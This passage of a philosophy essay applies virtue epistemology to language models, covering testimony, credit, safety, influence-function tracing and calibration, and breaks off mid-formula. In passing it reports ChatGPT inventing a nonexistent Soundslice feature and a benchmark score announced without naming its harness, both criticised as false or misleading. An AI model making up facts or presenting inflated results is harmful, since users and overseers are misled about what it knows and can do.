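Greco has since changed his answer. In *The Transmission of Knowledge*, he recalls that Lackey's objection first led him to think about testimony. He now treats what Morris learns as a *joint achievement*. In one chapter, *Joint Agency and the Role of Trust in Testimonial Knowledge* (2020), he argues that the speaker and hearer pass on knowledge together, which involves a special kind of cooperation and trust. The credit belongs to the pair, even though Morris does less, because each of them does their part.

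This explains the Chicago case well. The passer-by wants Morris to find the tower, Morris relies on her to tell him the truth, and each knows what the other is doing. But Lovelace's biographers had no such relationship with a language model. Many people whose writing went into the training text died before language models existed, and others object to the use of their work.

Discussions of machines and testimony usually treat the machine as the speaker, but a model learning from text is in the position of the hearer. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate. He presumes that current AI systems have no such intentions and so can't literally testify, and he proposes that philosophers treat them *as if* they were human testifiers when that helps to answer a question. The people who wrote a model's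 training text did intend to communicate, though with readers other than the model.

A person can learn from words meant for somebody else. If a tourist standing behind Morris overhears the directions, she can find the tower too, though neither Morris nor the passer-by has cooperated with her. But on Greco's account she seems to need more ability of her own than Morris does. Greco describes a common view that testimony spares hearers the usual work of finding things out for themselves. If Greco explains this by cooperation, then someone outside the cooperation still has to do that work, by treating the words as evidence and judging how good it is. Greco doesn't apply this to language models, but it suggests that a model can't know Lovelace's birthday just by taking her biographers' word for it, and would have to be competent at judging sources.

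People who write example answers for fine-tuning come closer to being the model's partners, because they write for the model. A user who puts a fact in the prompt comes closer still. But joint action in Greco's sense requires both sides to act as agents, and a system without intentions can't share an intention. So joint achievement is the least helpful of the three replies for someone who wants to credit a model for getting the birth date right. It isn't needed for the sum, because the model doesn't rely on anyone's testimony for that answer.

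In *Defending virtue epistemology*, Page (2017) avoids this requirement by arguing that a knower's success is sometimes due to the abilities of an *information system* that includes the knower. The individual still has the true belief, but the ability that explains it belongs to the whole system, which needn't be a team with common intentions. Archives, biographers, web pages and a model could form such a system. But a part of a system isn't necessarily a knower. A library's catalogue helps readers find true books, but on Page's view the reader, not the catalogue, knows what the book says. His theory could explain how a user who reads the model's answer comes to know Lovelace's birthday, while leaving open whether the model knows it too.

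### Lackey's dilemma

Lackey thinks no adjustment to the idea of credit will work. A standard strict enough to exclude people in Gettier cases will also exclude Morris and many others who learn from testimony, while one weak enough to include Morris will also include people in Gettier cases.

Her main comparison is with Fiona, who drives past a field and correctly believes that she sees a barn. It is the only real barn in the area, and the farmers have surrounded it with façades that look just like barns from the road. Many philosophers say Fiona doesn't know it is a barn, yet her eyesight explains her true belief far more than anything Morris did explains his. Sosa accepts one side of the dilemma and says Fiona has animal knowledge. He denies even partial credit in older kinds of Gettier case, such as Mary's, where the believer's ability does nothing to explain why the belief is correct.

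Lackey replies that partial credit isn't enough for knowledge. In her example, a student named Isabella spends three days on a long mathematical proof. After the first day her roommate secretly deletes a negation sign, and after the second day adds one somewhere else. By chance the two changes cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She surely deserves some of the credit, because she would never have got there without her careful work, but she doesn't know that the conclusion is true.

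A similar accident could happen to a training text. Suppose a clerk miscopies the year of a little-known person's birth from 1815 to 1851, and years later a faulty scanner swaps the last two digits back. The scan is the only source that survives, and a model learns the year from it. The model's recall works exactly as it does for Lovelace, and we could inspect every number in the network without finding anything wrong, but the model is right by luck. Experiments that trace a recalled fact to a stored association can therefore show that the model didn't guess, but to show that it knows the fact, we would also have to look at how the information reached it.

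This suggests that we could deal with Isabella by requiring competence at every step that carries the truth from the person who discovered it to the person who ends up believing it. Morris meets this requirement, because the passer-by had learned her way round the city and he understood what she said. Isabella fails it because two of the steps in her proof's history were jokes, and the scanned date fails because two of its steps were mistakes. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio mention a related reply, that Morris's true belief manifests his competence even though his competence isn't the most salient cause of the belief, whereas a true belief in a Gettier case doesn't manifest the believer's competence.

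The requirement doesn't exclude Fiona, whose eyes worked properly, so anyone who thinks she lacks knowledge will need a further condition. Accepting it also means conceding a good deal to Lackey, because Morris now differs from Isabella in whether everyone else involved did their part, rather than in how much credit he himself deserves. At least for things we learn from others, the credit thesis can then be kept only in a social form.

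The sum doesn't depend on this kind of luck, because the answer didn't reach the model through a clerk or scanner. The model might have been lucky to acquire a mechanism for addition, but on Sosa's view its answers can still be apt.

### Tracing an answer to documents

Whether an answer was copied, assembled or worked out is partly an empirical matter. In principle, we could measure a document's contribution by retraining the model without it. That takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect with *influence functions*, a technique from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

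The method asks how the trained parameters would shift if one training document counted for slightly more, and how that shift would change a particular answer. In symbols, the influence of a document *z* on some measure *f* of the answer, such as its log-probability, is

influence(*z*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which the document's penalty rises fastest, and ∇*f* is the direction in which the answer's score rises fastest. *H*, the *Hessian*, records how sharply the average penalty curves in each direction. Dividing by it, in effect, adjusts for how much each change to the parameters would raise the penalty on the other documents.

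It is easier to see with a single parameter. Imagine a system that stores only a guess at someone's birth year. Its penalty is half the squared distance from the year in each document. Three documents say 1815 and one says 1819, so the guess that minimises the average penalty is 1816. The Hessian is 1. The gradient for the odd document is 1816 − 1819 = −3, so giving that document slightly more weight pushes the guess up at a rate of 3. Removing it means reducing its weight by a quarter, so the method predicts a guess of 1816 − 0.75 = 1815.25. The true result of removing it is 1815, so the estimate is close but not exact. (This system also shows averaging at its worst, since none of its documents says 1816. A language model averages probabilities and not years, so it wouldn't make quite this mistake.)

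The Hessian of a 52-billion-parameter model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it. They found that influence was usually spread over many training passages, with no sign that typical answers came from memorising a handful of them. In larger models, the influential passages tended to share the question's theme, while in smaller ones they often shared only some of its words. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero when it reversed the order of the key phrases, which fits the reversal curse. The models are old, and the estimates are for small changes in the weight given to a document in training, not for the full effect of leaving it out, so the study is useful mainly for its method.

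Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of estimate to compare factual questions with reasoning problems in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked documents from a sample of the pretraining text, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents tended to demonstrate a *procedure*, for example with a formula or a piece of code, and usually did not contain the answer. A document that influenced the answer to one problem tended to influence the answers to others that needed the same method.

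We would expect this division between the birth date and the sum. The factual documents contained the answer, while the procedural ones explained a method that the model then applied to numbers that weren't in them. A teacher who explains long division deserves some credit for the pupil's skill, but didn't do the pupil's homework. However, the result doesn't show that the model applied the method competently. A document about slopes could also have influenced it by strengthening a few rough rules of thumb. And since the researchers could rank only a small part of the pretraining text, they might have missed documents that contained the answers.

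OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the full training text of the institute's open models for passages that match parts of a model's answer word for word. The text runs to trillions of tokens, and the search takes seconds. A match shows only that the model could have copied the phrase. For example, "was born on 10 December 1815" would match many pages, regardless of which ones influenced the answer. The lack of a match does not show that the model worked something out, because it could have paraphrased a source.

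The two methods are more useful together. If a model's proof matched one in a published paper almost line by line, and that paper also strongly influenced the model's output, the paper's author should get most of the credit for the argument. If the most influential documents were textbooks on the same techniques, and only standard phrases matched, the argument would more plausibly be the model's own. Outsiders can't use either method on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the training text or the parameters.

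### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that we shouldn't think of large models as intelligent agents. They compare these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that other people have gathered. On this view, a model that gives Lovelace's birthday is a new way of consulting the people who wrote about her, and it deserves no more credit for the answer than a printing press does for what is in a book.

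The comparison suits the birth date well. A printing press can't print a sum or a proof that nobody has written, but that doesn't refute the view, because markets produce new information too. The price of wheat reflects what thousands of farmers and bakers know about their own harvests and customers, and none of them could have worked it out alone. A new proof could similarly emerge when a machine combines what many mathematicians wrote.

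But a 50-step proof differs from a market price, which no single participant calculates, because something has to put the right steps in the right order. If the steps came from the literature and a process inside the model ordered them, that process helps explain why the proof is correct. The model can still be a cultural technology. A human expert is also a product of her culture, and it doesn't follow that her culture deserves the credit for everything she does. Whether the model is an agent is a separate question, since attributability doesn't seem to require much agency.

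So the view usefully corrects announcements that describe what a model did as if it had started from nothing, but it is less persuasive as a reason to give the model no credit for anything.

### Two disputed discoveries

In October 2025, GPT-5 found papers that had already solved ten Erdős problems listed as open, and an OpenAI manager wrongly credited it with solving them. The model hadn't proved the theorems, just as Aino hadn't designed the metro, but finding the papers was also a success. Even Bloom, who keeps the list of problems, had missed them, and it takes some ability to recognise that an old paper settles a problem it may describe in different terms. The model also selected a source instead of averaging, since most pages that mentioned these problems presumably called them open.

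If GPT-5 had instead produced the arguments without mentioning the papers, the case would have been harder to judge, because it might have either rediscovered the arguments or recalled them from its training text. Someone would have had to compare its arguments closely with those in the papers. The distinction matters because a mathematician who independently proves a known theorem has still proved it, though she doesn't get credit for being first.

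The second dispute is more recent. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times (2026) reported that a Copenhagen group said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both statements can be true, because "helped to discover" can describe a large or small contribution.

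If the group is right, the credit depends on whether its findings reached the Claude that did the work, and on what Claude added to them. If the findings already contained the discovery and Claude restated it, Claude did what Morris would do if he repeated the directions to the next tourist, and the credit belongs to the group in Copenhagen. If they contained measurements, and Claude drew a correct conclusion that nobody in the group had drawn, Claude deserves credit for the inference and the group for the measurements. If Claude reached the result without using the findings, the group deserves credit for its earlier work but not for Claude's success.

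Records of what went into the model could help decide between these. One could remove the group's findings from the original prompts and run the model again several times. If it stopped reaching the result, the findings were necessary, though they might not have been sufficient. If it still reached the result, it might have used some other source or learned of the work in training, so one would also need to check the training text.

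The Copenhagen group also differs from Lovelace's biographers in a way that matters to Greco. By its own account, it gave its findings to Claude directly, as a user does, whereas people who write training text almost never address a model. If Claude could be a partner in joint action, this would be a better candidate for a joint achievement than anything a model recites from its training. If it couldn't, the scientists would have contributed no less, and an announcement that left them out would still credit Claude with their work.

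## Hidden helpers and the anti-luck condition

Fiona is looking at the only real barn in an area full of façades, and her eyesight is normal. If she still doesn't know that it is a barn, she must lack something other than ability. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) argues that knowledge has two separate requirements, ability and protection from luck, and that Fiona meets only the first.

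### Safety

A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false. Fiona's belief isn't safe, because she could easily have stopped in front of a façade and taken it for a barn. Pritchard calls this *environmental luck*. Unlike Mary, who never saw her husband, Fiona did see a barn, so the luck is all in her surroundings.

A belief that is very likely to be true could still easily have been false. In one of Pritchard's examples, Lottie has a ticket for a lottery with very long odds. After the draw, but before hearing the result, she concludes from the odds that she has lost. She is right, but Pritchard says she doesn't know it. She would know if she had read the result in a reliable newspaper, even though a misprint is more likely than a winning ticket. His explanation is that very little would have to be different for her ticket to have won, while more would have to go wrong for a careful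 newspaper to print the wrong numbers.

This causes trouble for language models, because their outputs are sampled at random. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9999 and "Sydney" 0.0001. The output could have been "Sydney" with nothing changed but the random number. If we treat the sampled output as the belief, it is never quite safe, however high the probability. That seems too strict, since people who know the capital of Australia sometimes say the wrong city by a slip of the tongue. It is better to ask whether the internal state that favours "Canberra" is safe, because that state stays the same from one draw to the next.

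Sums raise a different problem, because a true sum couldn't have been false. Pritchard's Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that displays random numbers and happens to show 156. He could easily have got another number and believed that instead. Pritchard concludes that safety depends on what someone would believe by the same method in similar circumstances, even if that is a different belief. By this standard, the memoriser's lucky guess of 95 is unsafe and the column adder's answer of 95 is safe.

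### Temp and the thermometer

Safety isn't enough for knowledge either. Pritchard's Temp forms his beliefs about a room's temperature by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and fluctuates at random, but a helper hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature matches the reading whenever Temp looks. Temp is always right and couldn't easily have been wrong, yet he doesn't know the temperature. Pritchard calls this the wrong *direction of fit*, because the temperature is adjusted to match the reading when the reading should depend on the temperature. He thinks no improved version of safety would exclude Temp, because such conditions require only that beliefs match the facts across a range of possible situations, and Temp's do.

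If knowledge requires ability, Temp doesn't know, since nothing he does explains why he is right. Greco also requires the knower's ability to be the main explanation of the success. Pritchard objects, much as Lackey does, that this requirement counts Fiona as knowing but seems to exclude Morris, and that demanding more ability would make it harder to include Morris.

Pritchard's solution is to ask for less ability and leave Fiona to the safety condition. He calls the result *anti-luck virtue epistemology*:

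- S knows that p if and only if S has a safe, true belief that p, and this belief is the product of S's relevant cognitive abilities, such that S's safe success is "to a significant degree creditable to her cognitive agency".

Morris can meet this definition, because he would have ignored an obviously drunk or evasive stranger, and Pritchard counts that as a significant contribution.

Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, objects that the definition still doesn't guarantee the right direction of fit. A new version of Temp's case shows how the definition might fail. Suppose Temp can tell the temperature to within two degrees from the feel of the air, and the helper then adjusts the room's temperature by the last degree or two to match his belief. Temp's belief is safe and owes much to his skill, but it is exactly right only because the room changed. Pritchard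 could reply that Temp's skill makes him roughly right, while the safety of his exact belief is due to the helper. That seems correct, but it means that ability must help explain why the belief is safe as well as why it is true.

### Whether Fiona knows

The argument for a separate safety condition relies heavily on the verdict that Fiona doesn't know. Sosa rejects that verdict and accepts that an apt belief can be unsafe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Turri and Lycan as also rejecting the verdict in cases like Fiona's. Jarvis and Littlejohn instead deny that beliefs like hers are apt. If they are right, Sosa's theory doesn't imply that she knows.

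Someone could deny that Fiona's belief is apt by saying that she has no ability to recognise barns in a place full of façades. Pritchard answers with the example of a pianist in a dry room that is surrounded by water and could flood at any moment. She couldn't play underwater, but while the room is dry she is using the same ability as on any other day. Likewise, Fiona is looking at a real barn and using her ordinary eyesight. The example is convincing, but it also helps Sosa, because if the surrounding water doesn't detract from the pianist's performance, it isn't obvious why the nearby façades should detract from Fiona's.

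Surveys don't help Pritchard either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments have found that non-philosophers overwhelmingly say that people in fake-barn cases do know. This doesn't prove them right, but Pritchard presents his theory as a way to respect intuitions we all share, and this one isn't widely shared outside philosophy. His argument from Temp is stronger, because even someone who rejects safety, as Sosa does, can agree that Temp's correct beliefs don't manifest any competence of his own.

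Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, identifies the underlying question as whether knowledge manifests powers in the actual world or depends on what happens in similar possible worlds. People who meet one of these conditions usually meet the other, but software can easily meet only one.

### Two copies of one model

Jesper Kallestrup and Pritchard take the argument from environmental luck further in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Twin Earth* (2014). They adapt Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like Earth, except that what looks like water is a different chemical, XYZ. In their version, as Broncano-Berrocal describes it in *Epistemic Dependence and Cognitive Ability*, a woman on Earth and her exact physical duplicate on another planet each believe that water is wet, and each is in contact with real water. Water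 is normal on the duplicate's planet too, but she happens to be in a region where she could easily have come across XYZ without noticing the difference. Kallestrup and Pritchard conclude that the woman on Earth knows that water is wet and her duplicate doesn't, though their bodies and the water in front of them are the same.

Kallestrup, in *From Epistemic Anti-Individualism to Epistemic Humility*, gives a more everyday example about testimony. A competent listener lives in a community where most speakers are reliable and other people monitor what is said. Without realising it, she is then moved to a community where third parties make sure most of the speakers she meets are unreliable. By luck she meets a reliable one and believes something true. Kallestrup says she would have known it in the old community but doesn't in the new one, although her abilities haven't changed.

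Anyone with a model's weights can make an exact copy of it, while exact duplicates of people are still science fiction. Suppose two copies of a model are asked what year a small-town theatre opened, and each searches a different archive. The first copy's archive is accurate throughout. In the second copy's archive, vandals have falsified 99 of the 100 pages about the theatre, but the search happens to return the one accurate page, which is the same page the first copy found. If both copies also use the same random numbers for sampling, they carry out the same computation and answer "1874".

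If the models have beliefs at all, only the copy with the accurate archive can know the date on Pritchard's definition, because the other could easily have found a false page and repeated it. On Sosa's account, the two answers are either both apt or both not apt, since the same competence produced them from the same page. Kallestrup and Pritchard's argument therefore implies that we could know everything about a network and the text it read and still not know whether its answer was knowledge. The argument has much less force when a model doesn't consult anything, since the vandals make no difference if both copies work out 36 + 59 without searching.

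Broncano-Berrocal tries to explain such differences while keeping the idea that knowledge is success through ability. He points out that besides abilities to get things done, we have *precautionary abilities*, which stop us from acting in bad conditions. A good sniper doesn't shoot when the wind would carry the bullet far off target, and a museum visitor who has heard that many of the paintings are forgeries stops forming beliefs about who painted them. If knowledge must also be due to precautions like these, then surroundings can affect whether someone's success manifests ability. For a model, comparing several pages before answering would be a precaution of this kind, and in the vandalised archive it would probably reveal that the pages disagreed.

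But neither copy in the example compared pages. If both lack the precaution, it can't explain why only one of them knows. If both have it but it wasn't triggered, it is hard to see why only one copy's success is due to the precaution.

Pritchard explains the difference better. He builds on Edward Craig's suggestion that people developed the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. Pritchard notes that a good informant could mean someone with a reliable ability or someone whose information we can rely on, and he thinks our concept of knowledge came to require both. We could rely on the copy with the accurate archive but not on the other. That matters to a user, but it doesn't affect credit. The two copies did the same thing with the same page, so they deserve the same amount of credit for "1874".

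### A guesser with a perfect checker

Temp's helper makes answers come out true by changing the facts. A more common kind of helper throws away the wrong answers before anyone sees them. Suppose someone asks which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to make 8,051. A model proposes a pair, and is right 10 percent of the time. A separate program multiplies the two numbers. If the product is wrong, it discards the pair and runs the model again, up to 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the user gets the right answer, 83 and 97, with a probability of

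1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

In the other 0.5 percent of cases, the user gets no answer. The checker blocks every wrong answer, so any answer that reaches the user is safe. A user who doesn't know about the checker will probably think the model is excellent at finding factors.

The model has some ability. The smaller factor has to be between 2 and 89, so picking at random from that range would succeed only about 1.1 percent of the time. The model might, for example, have narrowed the options to ten pairs whose last digits multiply to a number ending in 1. Its ability would then explain why 83 and 97 were among the ten, but it would have picked them from the ten by luck. Turri could give the model some credit despite its poor record, but its answer, considered on its own, was unsafe, because it would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

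The checker can always recognise the right pair, but it never proposes one. Its ability explains why the answer the user received is right, but not why the model produced that answer. Similarly, auditions explain why everyone in an orchestra can play, even though they didn't teach anyone.

The system has a competence that neither the model nor the checker has alone. It finds the factors 99.5 percent of the time, and this success depends on the model, the checker and the loop that connects them. If we apply Sosa's definition to the whole system, its answer is apt. This does not settle whether the system believes the answer, which is a harder question than whether the model does.

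We can see what each part contributes by replacing it. If we replace the checker with one that wrongly passes 5 percent of wrong pairs, the chance that a delivered answer is right falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

If we keep the perfect checker but replace the model with a program that picks the smaller number at random, every delivered answer is still right, but the user gets an answer only about 44 percent of the time. So the checker is why the user never gets a wrong answer, and the model is responsible for much of the system's success in finding a right one.

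A model deserves a larger share of the credit for a correct answer when that answer is harder to reach by chance. When a model finds a long proof that Lean accepts, we can trust the proof because Lean checked it, but the model deserves nearly all the credit for finding it.

### When the world changes to fit the answer

Pritchard also describes a man who wrongly thinks he is clairvoyant. His wife is very powerful and wants him to keep believing it, so she does what she can to make his predictions come true, and she can fix any horse race. Someone who knew this could safely bet on the horse he names. But he doesn't know which horse will win, because his wife makes the result match his prediction, just as the hidden helper makes the room's temperature match the reading on Temp's thermometer.

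Something a little like this happened to Soundslice, whose software scans photographs of sheet music so that people can play and edit the music. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes noticing that users were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. According to PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development*, he saw around five to ten of these a day for a month or two. People had read in ChatGPT's answers that they could import tablature into Soundslice and hear it, a feature Soundslice had never had. The company built the feature rather than put up disclaimers.

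ChatGPT's first statements about the feature were false, so they can't have been apt. Temp is never wrong in this way, because his helper acts every time he looks. But suppose the same version of ChatGPT kept telling people about the feature after the company had built it. Its statements would then be true because of what the company did, not because of any ability to find out what Soundslice could do. At most, they would manifest a good sense of what guitarists might want from such software.

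ChatGPT's later statements about Soundslice are unsafe as well as inapt, even though the feature exists and the company is unlikely to remove it. By the standard Pritchard applies to Mathema, we have to consider what else the same method would produce, and a model that makes up plausible features will sooner or later make one up for a company that doesn't build it. ChatGPT would be in Temp's position only if every company built whatever features it made up for them.

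A later model could say the same thing aptly if it had learned about the feature from Soundslice's website or Holovaty's post. Its answer would then depend on the facts in the right way, even though another model's mistake led to the feature.

### One model with two scores

Other software around a model can make a large difference without changing the facts or filtering the answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out how to play unfamiliar games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 percent with another.

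The 62.7 percent score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9 percent score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none.

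The difference is like that between a chess player who stays at the board and one who has to leave the room after every move, forgets what she was thinking and returns with only her notes. If the player who stayed won, we wouldn't credit a hidden helper. In Sosa's terms, the Provider Adapter seems to improve the model's shape, since the weights are the same in both tests and the adapter largely gives the model back its own earlier work.

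An earlier result supports this reading. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, scored 7.8 percent in the official harness and 38.3 percent when OpenAI's settings retained its reasoning and summarised old context. If software of this kind solved the games by itself, the older model should have come close to Astra's 99.9 percent. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups may differ in detail, but the gap is large.

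François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a distinction that a virtue epistemologist could accept. He rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general-purpose settings available to every user, as long as the developer reports them and the cost. If a harness contained hints about the games, part of the credit for the success would belong to the harness, but a harness that keeps the model's own reasoning takes no credit away from the model.

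Giving either score without naming its harness is still misleading. OpenAI announced the 99.9 percent, and TNW admits that its coverage compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two came from different harnesses. A fair comparison of the models' competence would require them to be in equally good shape.

### When a helper is part of the knower

It is tempting to say that whatever is inside the performer belongs to it and everything else is a helper. Pritchard discusses a case of Alvin Plantinga's that shows why this is wrong. Alvin has a brain lesion that makes him believe he has a brain lesion. He can't go wrong, and the cause is inside his head, but he doesn't know that he has a lesion, because his belief is true despite his abilities and not because of them. A quirk in a model's weights could similarly make it output a true sentence without being part of any competence.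 (Pritchard also requires an ability to fit in with the knower's other abilities, as Alvin's lesion does not.)

Things outside the body can be part of a person's ability. In *Defending virtue epistemology*, Page distinguishes aids that enhance an ability, such as glasses, from outside sources of information, such as a computer. He admits the distinction is somewhat obscure. For language models, we can make it clearer by asking whether the model's own processing uses what the helper provides, and whether the helper supplies answers the model didn't produce.

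By this test, retained reasoning is part of the performer, because the model produced it and uses it at every step. A search engine is a source, not part of the performer, because other people wrote the results the model uses. Those people deserve some of the credit.

The hidden checker is also outside the model, because the model's next attempt would be the same whether or not the checker had rejected the last one. But if the model multiplied each pair itself in its written reasoning and dropped those that failed, checking would be one of its own abilities, and its final answer could be apt. A checker that reports the failed pairs to the model is an intermediate case. If the model only avoids repeating those pairs, its success is still mostly due to the checker, but if it learns from them which pairs to try next, it is using the checker as a tool, and more of the success is its own.

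Temp's helper is plainly external to him. If the helper left, Temp would keep reading the thermometer the same way but would usually be wrong.

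## Animal knowledge, reflective knowledge and judging when to answer

The hidden checker in the factoring example threw away a model's wrong answers before the user saw them. A person who isn't sure of an answer can do something similar without help by saying "I don't know". Sosa thinks judging well when to answer is part of the best kind of knowledge. This judgment would also make language models more useful, because users often can't tell a model's guesses from the answers it reaches through ability.

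### Choosing which shots to take

An archer in a competition has to shoot when her turn comes, but a hunter can wait for a better target. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa imagines a hunter, Diana, who has to judge before each shot whether her chance of hitting is good enough. Her shot is *meta-apt* if she takes an appropriate risk and does so through her competence at choosing shots.

A shot can be apt without being meta-apt. Suppose Diana has been drinking and the weather is stormy. She shouldn't risk a shot, but she is still just sober enough to shoot well, the wind happens to drop, and she hits the target through skill. On a calm day, she might sensibly choose an easy target and miss. That shot would be meta-apt but not apt.

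The best shots are *fully apt*, meaning they are apt because they are meta-apt. Diana's sound judgement of the risk must guide her to a shot she has the skill to make. If she judged the risk correctly but then tossed a coin to decide whether to shoot, a hit would still be apt, but not fully apt, because her judgement would not have guided her decision.

Sosa applies the same levels to belief. Suppose three people correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia. Ann remembers it dependably but has no view about how good her memory is, so she has animal knowledge. Ben also competently judges that his memory for capitals is good. That gives him reflective knowledge, but he would have answered "Canberra" even if he had thought his memory was terrible. Cara answers because she competently judges that she gets questions like this right, and she would have declined to name the capital of Palau.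 She knows *full well* that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

Sosa reached this position in stages. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, in 1991 he required reflective knowers to have a broadly coherent view of their own faculties. By 2007 he required only an apt belief that their first belief was apt. He then added the idea of guidance, which distinguishes Cara from Ben.

Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, allows for a modest degree of reflective knowledge when the assessment of risk is subconscious, and reserves the highest degree for conscious assessment. He contrasts both with blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they aren't aware of seeing. Someone with blindsight who doesn't know about this ability can have animal knowledge, but nothing higher.

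Declining to answer can also manifest competence. In his interview with Marshall, Sosa says that the proper aim is to make an attempt if and only if it would be apt. A hunter can go wrong by shooting when she is likely to miss, or by holding back when she would have hit. If she shot only at targets a foot away, she would be very reliable but not very impressive. The same would be true of a model that answered questions about the capital of France and declined all others.

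### Kornblith's objection

Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection deserves this special status. Kornblith (2009) argues in *Sosa in perspective* that the distinction between animal and reflective knowledge can't serve the purpose Sosa gives it. In his 2012 book *On Reflection*, he objects more generally that reflecting on a belief just means using more psychological processes, which are as fallible as the ones that produced the belief. If a belief needs approval because the process that produced it might have failed, the approval seems to need approval too, and so on without end. People who examine their own beliefs also often find reasons to keep them and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

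A fallible check can make the answers a person gives more reliable if it approves a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose Ben's memory gives him 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If his self-assessment approves 90 percent of each, 80 percent of the approved answers are right, the same as without the check. If it instead approves 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, he keeps 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so about 92 percent of the approved answers are right, though he also loses 8 right answers.

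Sosa thinks we are right to trust our memories and other people without reflection for most of an ordinary day, and he doesn't claim that reflection is infallible. But in courts, laboratories and doctors' offices, we have to weigh the reasons for a belief, including how reliably we acquired it. He also argues that suspending judgment is a second-order matter, because to suspend properly you have to respond to the risk that you would be wrong if you answered, which is a fact about your own competence.

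Sosa compares the circle of checks to the science of vision. Scientists use their eyes to find out how eyes work, and nobody thinks this discredits their results. The comparison is a fair reply to the impossible demand that we prove our faculties reliable without using any of them, but it doesn't show that any particular act of reflection is worth much.

Kornblith also objects that not every distinction is worth drawing, since we could distinguish knowledge acquired on even-numbered days from knowledge acquired on odd-numbered ones. But the example of Ben's memory shows that this distinction is useful, because someone who can tell fairly well when they are right can withhold many of their wrong answers, which helps anyone who relies on them.

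A narrower dispute concerns Fiona, who sees the only real barn among many façades. Sosa used to say that she has animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge. Kornblith replied that if the nearby façades don't spoil her competence to recognise a barn, they shouldn't spoil her competence to assess herself either. Carter and McKenna defend Sosa in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*. They argue that Fiona can see a barn without being able to tell whether conditions are good for seeing barns, but can't competently assess her own eyesight without being able to tell that. Their defence is good, but Sosa has since abandoned the view. By 2021 he held that Fiona has reflective knowledge as well, because people may take normal conditions for granted without being negligent.

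Kornblith seems right that reflection is not a fundamentally different kind of process from the ones it assesses. If so, second-order competence is easier to imagine in a machine. It could be one more mechanism that tracks how likely the first-order ability is to succeed and influences whether the machine answers.

### Calibration is not enough

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Calibration is the most common measure of a model's self-assessment, but a calibrated model's confidence may still not distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong.

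Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. On 500 of them it has a 95 percent chance of being right, and on the other 500 it has a 25 percent chance. If it answers them all, it will get about 600 right. If it states 60 percent confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to answer. A model that stated 95 percent for the first group and 25 percent for the second would also be calibrated, and it could use its confidence to answer the first group and decline the second.

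For a model to choose which questions to answer, its confidence must also guide whether it answers. Suppose the second model's developers had trained it to decline any question containing the word "obscure" and to answer all others. Its stated confidence would be accurate but would have no effect on which questions it answered, just as Diana's judgement had no effect on the coin.

Second-order competence in a model would have three parts: an internal assessment that distinguishes likely successes from likely failures, the ability to abstain, and a mechanism that makes abstaining depend on the assessment. For people, Carter and McKenna add a test of guidance, which is whether someone treats reasons to doubt their competence as reasons to doubt the beliefs it gave them. By the same test, a model that learned that its search tool was returning falsified pages should become less willing to repeat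 what it had found there. Applying these conditions to models is an inference from Sosa's theory.

### When it pays to answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models so often answer when they should abstain. A *hallucination* here is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions.

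If a model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

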